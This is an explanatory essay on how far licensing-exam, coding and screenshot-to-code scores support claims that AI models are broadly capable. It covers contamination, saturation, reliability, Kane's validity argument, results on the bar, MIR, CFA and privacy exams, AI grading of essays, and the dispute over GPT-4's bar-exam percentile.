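# What professional exams, coding tests and image-to-code tasks show about the breadth of general-purpose AI models

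## From a test score to a claim about breadth

A general-purpose AI model is trained to handle many unrelated kinds of task, such as answering a question about contract law, writing a sorting routine and translating a menu. Nobody can test such a model on everything people might ask of it, so developers and researchers use samples: licensing exams for lawyers and doctors, programming problems and, for models that accept pictures, tasks such as rebuilding a web page from a screenshot. They then often treat the scores as evidence for a much broader claim, that the model is capable across many fields.

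This way of arguing took its present public form on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, described a large multimodal model, one that accepts images or other media as well as text, and claimed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed exam and competitive programming results in a single table. The model placed around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam and below the fifth percentile on the programming site Codeforces. ITPro's *OpenAI announces multimodal GPT-4 promising "human-level performance"* described a livestream in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, had the model turn a photo of a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, singled out the test scores the same day. A later review of the model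 series, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credits the release with setting a precedent for how developers report capabilities.

OpenAI was fairly careful in describing the model. It called the model less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios and admitted to simple reasoning errors that did not seem to fit with "competence across so many domains". OpenAI treated the scores as establishing that breadth and the errors as needing explanation, but a sceptic could take the errors as a reason to question the breadth. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what a test score can support.

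### Benchmarks, contamination and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA grew tired of grand promises. The agency began to fund work on concrete problems and to measure progress on data the developers had not seen.

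Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid when developers train models on much of the public internet. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems were in GPT-4's training data, so it scored each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two results. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it dropped that benchmark from the report. Such checks rely on matching text, so they may well miss a question that someone has paraphrased on a forum.

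A test is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The measure approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

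The count depends heavily on how the team estimates noise. To keep huge tests from dominating, the team uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On an invented 400-question test where the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.84 with 20 effective questions, which falls in the "high" band, but 0.03 with all 400. Across the real benchmarks, the order hardly changes between the two settings (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks from fresh to worn out is therefore much more reliable than the claim that about half are worn out.

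Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a good test may mean that models have mastered the task. A saturated test can still support a claim about breadth by helping to show that a model is competent at that task, even though the test no longer ranks the leading models.

### Level, breadth and reliability

A reader may take a score to show how well a model does a task (its level), how many kinds of task it can do competently (its breadth), or how consistently it performs (its reliability). Models are strong in one of these and weak in another more often than one might expect.

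*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind framework for grading progress toward artificial general intelligence, separates performance from generality. In the definitions that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces, performance is how well a system does a given task compared with humans, and generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. Breadth can therefore be measured only after a target is set. Suppose a model outperforms 95% of practitioners at tax questions, 60% at translation and 30% at reading floor plans. It is competent at two of these jobs if the target is the median practitioner, but at only one if the target is the ninetieth percentile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo as superb within a single domain, and early chatbots such as Bard as broad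 but inconsistent.

A very high score on a hard task does not guarantee competence on an easy one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results on a test of reading analogue clocks, where the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%.

Two models with the same average score can differ in reliability. For example, two models could each succeed on half of all attempts at ten tasks, but the steady model solves the same five tasks every time and never solves the others, while the erratic model solves every task on half its tries. A user can safely give the steady model five of the tasks, but can't safely give the erratic model any. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task repeatedly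 and averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The steady model scores 1 and the erratic model scores 0. They combined this with measures of robustness to rewording and faults, and of how well a model's stated confidence tracks its success. Across 15 models, the combined measure had improved only slightly with recent gains in accuracy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on families of four close variants of an elementary question. A model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but passed only 85.8% of families on average. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen tries right for only about 61% of families (0.97 to the power 16). The errors must therefore cluster on particular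 questions. Errors may be rarer on easy questions in general, because the team built the set from questions that at least one model had already failed.

### Four steps from an answer to breadth

Michael Kane, a scholar of educational measurement, developed an argument-based account of validity that lays out the reasoning from a score to a conclusion. In his account, validity is a property of a proposed interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this reasoning as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M yields an inference I only together with assumptions A. The task is then to find evidence for A.

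*Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) summarises Kane's view that test users make at least three inferences: scoring, generalization and extrapolation. His fuller version adds implication, the step to a decision about the test taker. For a claim about breadth, the last step is instead to infer competence over many kinds of task from success on several tasks outside the test.

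A hypothetical model, Model M, correctly answers 160 of 200 multiple-choice bar exam questions and writes programs that pass the tests for 90 of 100 coding problems. It also reproduces a shop's web page from a screenshot, and a comparison program rates the match at 95%. Its developer announces that the model is broadly capable.

The marks themselves may be wrong. The answer key for the bar questions may contain mistakes, and the tests run on each coding solution can let a faulty program through or reject a sound one. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug-fixing tasks, contains tests that reject correct solutions. A program that marks the web page by comparing pictures could give full marks to a shop whose "Buy" button does nothing. Auditors check scoring by reviewing the answer key, rereading a sample of passed and failed answers, and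 having experts grade the work again.

Generalization is the step from these questions to others like them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice: the test data are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination breaks the independence. The question of numbers is arithmetic. With 80% correct on 200 questions the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so Model M's true rate on such questions plausibly lies between 74% and 86%. No comparable calculation exists for the web page. One page is a demonstration, and so was Brockman's sketch. Fresh questions, reworded questions and repeated runs all test this step. (Machine-learning researchers mostly use "generalization" for a model's own ability to cope with new inputs. Kane's sense, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining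 and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) warns, is closer to whether a result would replicate.)

Inferring breadth from these scores means extrapolating from answering multiple-choice bar questions to writing a legal research memo, from solving short coding problems to changing a large program that somebody else wrote, and from copying one page to building a site that customers use. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a score predicts performance outside the test. Researchers can estimate it by giving many models both the test and the real work and comparing the results.

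ImageNet is an image-labelling benchmark behind much of the progress in computer vision. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. Results on other image collections were similar, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings carry over far better than absolute scores. This is a problem for claims of breadth, because a broad model must reach a threshold on each kind of task. The claim that a model is better at law than its rival may hold well beyond the exam even if the claim that it is competent at law does not.

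Even if Model M can write memos, repair software and build websites, those are only three kinds of work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning is consistent with general capability, but also with narrower hypotheses, in which a model succeeds when the format is familiar, the material overlaps with its training data, the job is short and nothing changes while it works. These hypotheses predict the same results on every test in the set and differ only outside it, so a fifth and sixth test with the same features would not help decide between them.

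Evidence can settle a claim about breadth if it varies the conditions suspected of affecting the scores, or if it samples tasks from a list somebody drew up before looking at the scores. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ten cognitive faculties as such a list and find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Moving from scores to a claim about breadth also depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles. A dozen tests with different names would cover only one ability if they all measured familiarity with exam prose.

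### What a set of different tests adds

A varied set of tests is much better evidence of breadth than one high score, because each result rules out a simple explanation of the others. A model might owe its bar exam score to memorised legal text, but that wouldn't help it write a program that passes hidden tests. Neither memorised law nor coding skill would help much in working out a page layout from a picture.

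High scores on several tests are stronger evidence of breadth when the tests differ more. Burnell and colleagues warn that quirks of format can inflate scores for both people and machines. They recommend mixing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, text with images, and single questions with multi-step tasks. By that standard, multiple-choice exams in law, medicine and accountancy together give less evidence of breadth than their range of subjects suggests, because they share a format.

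Reynolds considers scores that rise and fall together across many models stronger evidence than a count of domains. This is one reason researchers look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models. But correlation describes how models differ from one another and doesn't measure breadth, which concerns how many thresholds one model clears. If every model were poor at reading clocks, and the stronger models slightly less poor, clock-reading would correlate well with everything else and still be a gap in all of them.

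Kane held that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds adds that each inference must start from the same object, population and conditions that the previous one ended with, unless someone supplies evidence to cover the difference. The GPT-4 launch had such a gap. OpenAI ran the exams on the version of the model that had gone through post-training, the stage in which human feedback shapes a model's behaviour. It ran the standard benchmarks, including the Python coding test HumanEval, on the base model from before that stage. Image input was not yet available to the public. OpenAI did supply some of the missing evidence by showing that the two versions did equally well on average on the exams' multiple-choice questions. That comparison does not cover writing programs, so a claim about the breadth of either version has to assume that the other's scores carry over.

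## Professional exams taken by AI models

People who sit a licensing exam all get the same paper under the same rules from one examining body. Researchers who give the exam to a model have to decide most of this themselves, including where to find the questions, how to present them, how to handle pictures and who marks the written answers. Most of these choices shift a score by a few points, but in one Polish study the choice of marker changed a score by 77 points out of 100.

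### How a model sits an exam

The safest source of questions is an official paper published after the developer finished training the model, because the model can't have seen them. Few examining bodies publish such papers. The CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, has released no questions from its top-level exam since 2018, so researchers buy mock papers from exam-preparation firms. A paywall makes it less likely that the questions were in the model's training data, but a mock paper may be easier or harder than the real one. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent official papers and practice exams from study books. Its questions for physicians came from the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a bank of revision questions.

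The simplest prompt is the question and its options, with an instruction to reply with a letter. Researchers can also put worked examples first (few-shot prompting) or ask the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). Older models gained a lot from chain-of-thought prompting. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4's score on two mock papers for the middle level of the CFA exam rose from 55.7% to 69.9% when it was asked to reason. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 93.2% without the request and 92.0% with it. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so it presumably reasons whether or not anyone asks.

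Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and take a majority vote. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* that 23 models averaged 61.8% on multiple-choice questions when asked once and directly. With reasoning and a vote over five attempts, the models averaged 69.6%, at eleven times the cost.

A team that repeatedly adjusts its prompt while testing on one exam may end up with a prompt that happens to suit that exam. To guard against this, OpenAI got most of its multiple-choice exams in pairs, tuned its method on one exam in each pair, and ran the other once for the final score.

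If a question includes an X-ray or a graph, researchers can give the model the picture, give it only the text, or drop the question. OpenAI ran the tests both with and without the pictures and reported both scores.

A short program can mark multiple-choice answers by finding the chosen letter and comparing it with the key, but written answers need a reader. OpenAI hired one or two contractors with relevant marking experience for each set of formal essays. Human markers are slow and expensive, and some later studies use another model instead.

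### GPT-4's exam set

OpenAI's 2023 table of exam results has 34 rows. Fifteen are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school pupils take for university credit, and fourteen are admission tests, school competitions or programming problems. Only five relate to a profession: the bar exam, a question bank for physicians and three theory papers for sommeliers. The table below gives a selection.

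| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | 298 / 400 | 213 / 400 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Advanced Sommelier (theory only) | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 163 / 170 | 157 / 170 | 147 / 170 |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
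| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 36 / 150 | 36 / 150 |

GPT-4 improved greatly on its predecessor in calculus, law and medicine, but not at all in the two exams that depend most on essay writing. Human markers graded the essays in both. Access to pictures raised its score on graduate-admission mathematics and lowered it on the AMC 10, which suggests that some of these differences are noise. A separate team from the legal software company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre produced the bar exam result, and later researchers disputed its percentile.

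### Medicine

Spain's MIR exam determines which medical graduates get a publicly funded training post in a hospital. In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the official 2026 exam on 27 January, two days after its release. The models could not have trained on those questions, although earlier exams cover much of the same material. The researchers prompted each model in Spanish, giving it the questions once with no further instruction and once with a request to act as a specialist who prepares candidates for the exam.

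The final paper had 200 valid questions, each with four options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, answered 199 correctly without the role instruction and 197 with it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 198 with the instruction. A group of 51 doctors who teach at AMIR, an academy for MIR candidates, scored 194 without books or AI. The average candidate scored 131, but this figure comes from people who volunteered their answer sheets through an app and may not represent all candidates.

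The top models differ by only a few questions, and the team did not test whether their order would hold in repeated runs. The progress since earlier papers is much clearer. On the 2024 exam, OpenAI's o1 scored 93.2%, or about fourteen wrong answers in 200, compared with one for GPT-5.2.

Twenty-four of the questions came with an image, such as a scan or an electrocardiogram. GPT-5.2 at high effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got all 24 right when they had the images, while the average candidate got 15. However, the AMIR teachers also got all 24 right without seeing the images, and models often did well without them too. Many of these questions can evidently be answered from the text alone, so the result is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

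Healthcademia, an education company, funded the study and employs one of its authors. The company's chatbot scored 171, well below the leading models, so the results show no obvious bias toward the sponsor. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues caution against treating a multiple-choice score as evidence of clinical competence. Researchers test that in clinical studies with real users.

### Finance

The CFA programme has three levels. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions based on case descriptions, and Level III adds written answers about managing portfolios. Patel and colleagues assembled 980 mock questions, with 540 for Level I, 176 for Level II and 264 for Level III. Half of the Level III questions needed written answers. The Level I and II questions came from the CFA Institute's practice material, and the Level III questions came from AnalystPrep,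 an exam preparation firm. To pass Level I, a model had to score 70% overall and at least 60% in every subject. Level II required 60% overall and at least 50% in every subject, and Level III required an average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written halves.

All six reasoning models in the study passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best Level I score, 97.6%, and GPT-5 had the best Level II score, 94.3%. On Level III, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on multiple choice, with 86.4%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored highest on written answers, with 92.0%. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, failed every level.

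The errors cluster by subject. Calculation used to be the weak point, but the reasoning models now make almost no mistakes in quantitative methods and have more trouble with ethics. On Level II, GPT-5 got 17% of the ethics questions wrong and both Gemini models got 21% wrong. xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each missed 11 of 24, so they met the 50% minimum for the subject by one question.

The strangest result is in performance measurement on Level III, where GPT-5 got nine of twelve questions wrong, as many as GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 missed only four. Twelve questions are too few to show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4 here, but they show that a good overall score can hide a weak area.

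A few of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. One question was about Modigliani and Miller's theorem that, without taxes, a firm's value does not depend on its mix of debt and equity. GPT-5 chose the option that a rise in the cost of equity exactly offsets the greater use of cheaper debt. The key's answer was that shareholders demand a higher return as debt grows, but its explanation adds that the overall cost of capital stays the same. That is very close to GPT-5's answer, which a finance lecturer could reasonably defend.

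The earlier study, by Shetty and colleagues at New York University, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the company GoodFin, covered only Level III. They tested 23 models on 60 multiple-choice and 43 essay questions, also from AnalystPrep. The top models scored about the same on multiple choice, mostly between 71% and 75%, but their essay scores differed widely. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall score, 79.1%, against a pass mark of 65%.

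That figure is somewhat inflated because it averages o4-mini's best multiple-choice score under one style of prompt with its best essay score under another. A human candidate cannot sit each half several ways and keep the better result. Palmyra-Fin, a model trained for finance, reached 63.4%, well behind the leading general-purpose models. This is modest evidence of breadth, because the best models passed without specialist finance training.

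Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its best multiple-choice score on Level III was 76.7% in the first and 86.4% in the second, although both teams bought their questions from the same firm. The sets had 60 and 132 questions, so chance could explain the gap. A single mock exam therefore gives only a rough idea of a model's ability.

Results were much weaker on questions that clients actually ask. In 2025 EncorEstate Plans, which sells estate-planning software to financial advisers, put 46 common client questions to four chatbots. Its estate planners and paralegals graded the answers from A to F, as described in *Are ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, and Google AI Mode Accurate and Effective*. InvestmentNews' *AI chatbots were tasked with estate planning queries; here's how they scored* (2025) reported that 69% of Claude's answers and 63% of Perplexity's earned an A or a B. Nearly half of ChatGPT's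 got a D or an F.

Google's AI Mode had the worst result, with a failure rate of 61%. It stopped partway and left 28 questions unanswered. Since 28 is 61% of 46, the unanswered questions may account for all of its failures.

The study is better evidence about what an ordinary user of a free chatbot got in 2025 than about the limits of the best models, so it gives little support to the conclusion that models can pass finance exams but can't advise clients. The company that ran it tested free versions of the chatbots, according to PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams*, whereas the CFA teams used some of the strongest models available and prompted them carefully. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need professional backup.

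### Law and privacy

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have given their final exams to OpenAI's models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that o3, a reasoning model, received three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B on eight exams in spring 2025. Three semesters earlier, the professors found that GPT-4-turbo would have received grades from B+ to D.

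The professors explained two of o3's lowest grades. In administrative law, o3's training data did not include the Supreme Court decision that overruled *Chevron*, a central case on the powers of government agencies. In secured transactions, the professors forgot to give o3 part of the instructions.

The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 at an even higher effort setting. It received two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* The professors suggest that progress on their exams may have levelled off and that GPT-5.5 arguably did worse than o3.

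The average grades give their claim little support. If an A counts as 4 points and each plus or minus as a third of a point, o3 averages 3.79 and GPT-5.5 averages at least 3.92, because at least three of GPT-5.5's grades were straight As. GPT-5.5 falls level or slightly behind only if o3's two explained grades are dropped, which raises o3's average to 4.0. Dropping the exam with missing instructions is fair because the professors made that mistake, but dropping administrative law is harder to justify because that exam partly tests knowledge of current law.

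Six of GPT-5.5's eight grades were below an A+, so it still had room to improve. But eight exams a year, with a new class setting the curve each time, cannot distinguish a plateau from a small gain or loss. The professors say the pattern may be noise. They can be far more confident about the jump from GPT-4-turbo to o3 because it was much larger.

The Faculty Lounge's *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025) describes LEXam, a set of law questions that a team at ETH Zürich built from 340 exams in 116 courses. It includes 2,841 questions that call for long written answers. In 2025, the team still considered long-form legal reasoning a key challenge for models.

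In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models four official sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The exams are for certifying privacy officers, who make sure companies follow data-protection law. The 369 multiple-choice questions covered American privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance. The team removed one other question, which asked candidates to put items in order, because it did not fit the prompt.

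Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 340 questions correctly (92.1%) and GPT-5 answered 337. The association keeps its scoring formula secret, but Witherspoon and colleagues treat a score of about 83% to 85% as a sure pass, and both models exceeded that on every exam. The smallest model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 65.3% overall.

The breakdown by topic is less reliable than the totals. It shows the models averaging 95% on workplace privacy, 66% on state privacy laws and 46% on emerging technologies. But on the technology exam, GPT-5's correct answers by topic add up to 67, while its total is 81. There is an error in the counting, which may partly explain the low scores on some topics.

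### When a model marks the written answers

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the 2025 exam. The models had the same time limits as human candidates and answered questions the team had not seen. Unlike the humans, the models could search statutes and past rulings.

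GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the multiple-choice test and Bielik 70%. Claude got 20 questions right, but it answered only 30 of the 50 because the team hit limits on how fast it could query the model.

The official jury then marked the written judgments. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark them, giving it the jury's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Candidate | Use of law, jury (of 30) | Use of law, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, jury (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
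|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the jury failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. The two markers gave nearly the same marks for style but very different marks for substance. The jury found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case, that Claude had cited articles that do not exist, and that Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4o largely overlooked such faults. The polished prose impressed even the jury at first, and its members noticed the problems only on closer reading.

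Model markers are sometimes stricter than human ones. Shetty and colleagues had a certified CFA examiner and GPT-4.1 mark the same 989 essay answers. The examiner gave an average of 68.4 and GPT-4.1 gave 62.8, though they gave the same mark to about 70% of answers. GPT-4.1 did not favour its own answers, giving them an average of 54.4 while the examiner gave them 68.5. This was the largest gap for any of the 23 models.

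The instructions in GPT-4.1's prompt to be strict and follow the marking scheme exactly may explain some of this harshness. The kind of question probably matters too. Each CFA essay question had its own marking scheme and was worth three or four points on average. The Polish criteria award up to 30 points for something as broad as the use of legal provisions, which leaves a marker far more room to reward an answer that only sounds right.

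Six American law professors got more encouraging results when they had a newer model, GPT-5, mark final exams in four subjects from leading law schools, according to the ABA Journal. With a detailed marking scheme, the correlation between its grades and the professors' own reached 0.93.

A high correlation between two markers shows that they rank answers in roughly the same order, but not that they agree on which answers should pass. For example, the Polish totals have a correlation of about 0.80, although GPT-4o's marks averaged 63 points above the jury's. (Three candidates are far too few for a reliable estimate.) A marker this generous might do little harm on a law school curve, where only the order counts, but it would pass everyone in a licensing exam with a fixed pass mark.

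Patel and colleagues used only o4-mini to mark the written half of CFA Level III, which affects how far to trust the later CFA results. They acknowledge that model markers tend to give long answers higher marks. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when they asked it to show its reasoning, and some of that rise may have come from the length of its answers.

The passes are more certain than the exact scores. GPT-5 had the narrowest margin, with about 75% on multiple choice and 72% on the written questions. It needed about 51% on the written questions to reach the required average, so its pass would be wrong only if o4-mini had overmarked them by about 20 points. An error that large would be several times the average gap between marker and examiner in the earlier CFA study, though well below the gap in Poland.

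### What the exams leave out

These exams test knowledge of law, medicine, finance and privacy rules, and the ability to apply it to a short written case. The best models now pass most of the exams researchers have given them. The tasks vary much less than the subjects. Most questions take a few minutes and come with the relevant facts already selected, and even the Polish judgment takes only two hours. A lawyer working on a dispute for months has to find out which facts matter, and a good part of the job is noticing that a document is missing.

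Researchers also tend to leave out the parts of a qualification that a written exam cannot test. OpenAI's sommelier results cover theory but not tasting or serving wine. The Polish exam ends with an interview about the candidate's character and professional skills, which the models did not take. For Spanish doctors, the MIR leads to several years of supervised hospital work, where they need to examine patients and talk to them, skills that a multiple-choice exam does not test.

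Examining bodies can set such narrow papers because they already know a good deal about the candidates. Anyone who applies to the Polish chamber must have a law degree, a professional legal qualification and at least five years' experience in procurement and civil law, so the exam needs to check only what those requirements leave uncertain. A model has no such background, so the same mark is weaker evidence that it has the abilities that examiners take for granted in human candidates.

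Most occupations are missing from this research. Researchers have favoured office professions that require written tests for entry. Software testers also have certification exams, but adding these would broaden the subjects covered more than the kinds of task. Cooks, carers, electricians and sales staff mainly show their competence by doing the job, and a written exam could test only a small part of that competence.

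## Comparing a model's exam result with human candidates

GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 out of 400 means little to most readers, so OpenAI also reported that it would rank around the 90th percentile of human candidates. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so the same answers can earn very different percentiles depending on who is in the group.

### The simulated bar exam

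Most American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes twelve hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 points come from six essays, and 80 come from two performance tests. In each performance test, candidates have 90 minutes to write a document such as a legal memo, using a case file and a small library of legal sources.

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. They used official multiple-choice questions from past exams, and essays and performance tests from July 2022, ten months after the model's training data ended. OpenAI checked the training data for the questions and found none. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the average human candidate, and its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6.

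The team converted these results into 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests, for a total of 297. (OpenAI's 298 includes one more point for multiple choice.) States that use the exam set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 would have passed in all of them. To get more detailed essays, the team gave GPT-4 the parts of each written question one at a time, which gave it an advantage over human candidates.

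### From the 90th percentile to the 45th

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The closest thing to a source that Martínez (2024) found, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

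Most candidates take the exam in July, and most of those who take it in February have already failed once. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. On the Illinois charts, the median February candidate scored about 264 and the median July candidate about 282. GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile when compared with the scores of July candidates.

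Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam. Nobody publishes a distribution of scores for first-time candidates alone, so Martínez estimated one, assuming that the scores follow a normal curve. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled 143.8 to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, using σ = (x − μ)/z. Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the point on a standard normal curve below which the share of scores equals New York's first-time failure rate.

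His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates.

Finally, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. On his curve that is about 31% of first-time candidates, all of whom scored below GPT-4. Of the remaining 69%, about 31 points' worth scored below GPT-4, and 31/69 gives the 45th percentile. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

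| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's estimate that GPT-4 ranks at the 15th percentile for writing is probably a few points too low. It leaves out everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, but some of those people pass because they do well on multiple choice. Including them would add weak writers to the comparison group and raise GPT-4's rank.

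The right comparison group depends on the claim. People who passed are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with new lawyers, but candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so their ranking means less than it would on a competitive entrance test. Using February candidates is hard to justify for any general claim. A claim about breadth depends on reaching a set standard in each field, so the pass matters more than the percentile, and GPT-4 passed regardless of the comparison group. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 also remains after the percentiles are corrected, since GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates.

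Public announcements made the percentile harder to interpret. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, reported that the model scored 75% on the bar exam, "good enough to place in the 90th percentile". The percentile was for the whole exam, but the model scored 75% on the multiple-choice questions alone.

### Doubts about the score itself

All four percentiles depend on GPT-4's score of 298 being correct. Martínez checked that score separately, starting with the multiple-choice half. GPT-4 got 75.6% over 50 runs, almost exactly the original result. The two prompts used in those runs did about equally well, so he tried two that differed more. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and detailed instructions. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

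He had more serious doubts about the written half. Official graders work from a detailed marking guide and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a practising attorney, instead marked GPT-4's answers together, comparing them with "representative good answers" that Maryland's examiners had published. Nobody outside the examining board knows what marks those answers received. The two also knew they were marking a model's work. Lawyers outside the team read a sample and gave marks at least as high, but they apparently didn't use the official guide either.

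Converting the essay scores to points adds another uncertainty. The 84 points for the essays are exactly 4.2/6 of the 120 available, so the team seems to have used a simple proportion. In a real exam, the points would depend on how the essays compared with other candidates' essays, so an average of 4.2 could be worth more or less than 84 points.

A small error in the written score would change GPT-4's ranking substantially. Martínez calculates that if the true score were nine points lower, GPT-4's writing would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. But GPT-4 would have to lose more than 28 of its 140 written points to fail at a pass mark of 270. Katz and colleagues therefore had good support for reporting a pass, while OpenAI had much less support for a precise rank.

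### Why an exam can stand for wider skill in people

Daniel Koretz, an educational measurement expert quoted in No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, calls test scores "a small sample of behavior" that is valuable only if it supports conclusions about something larger. For lawyers, the sample leaves out much of the job. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate.

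Examiners can still learn something about these skills from a written exam, because among people with similar schooling, those who have the skills it tests tend to have these too. Someone who can follow a complicated set of facts in an essay question can usually also follow a client's story, and has had conversations since childhood.

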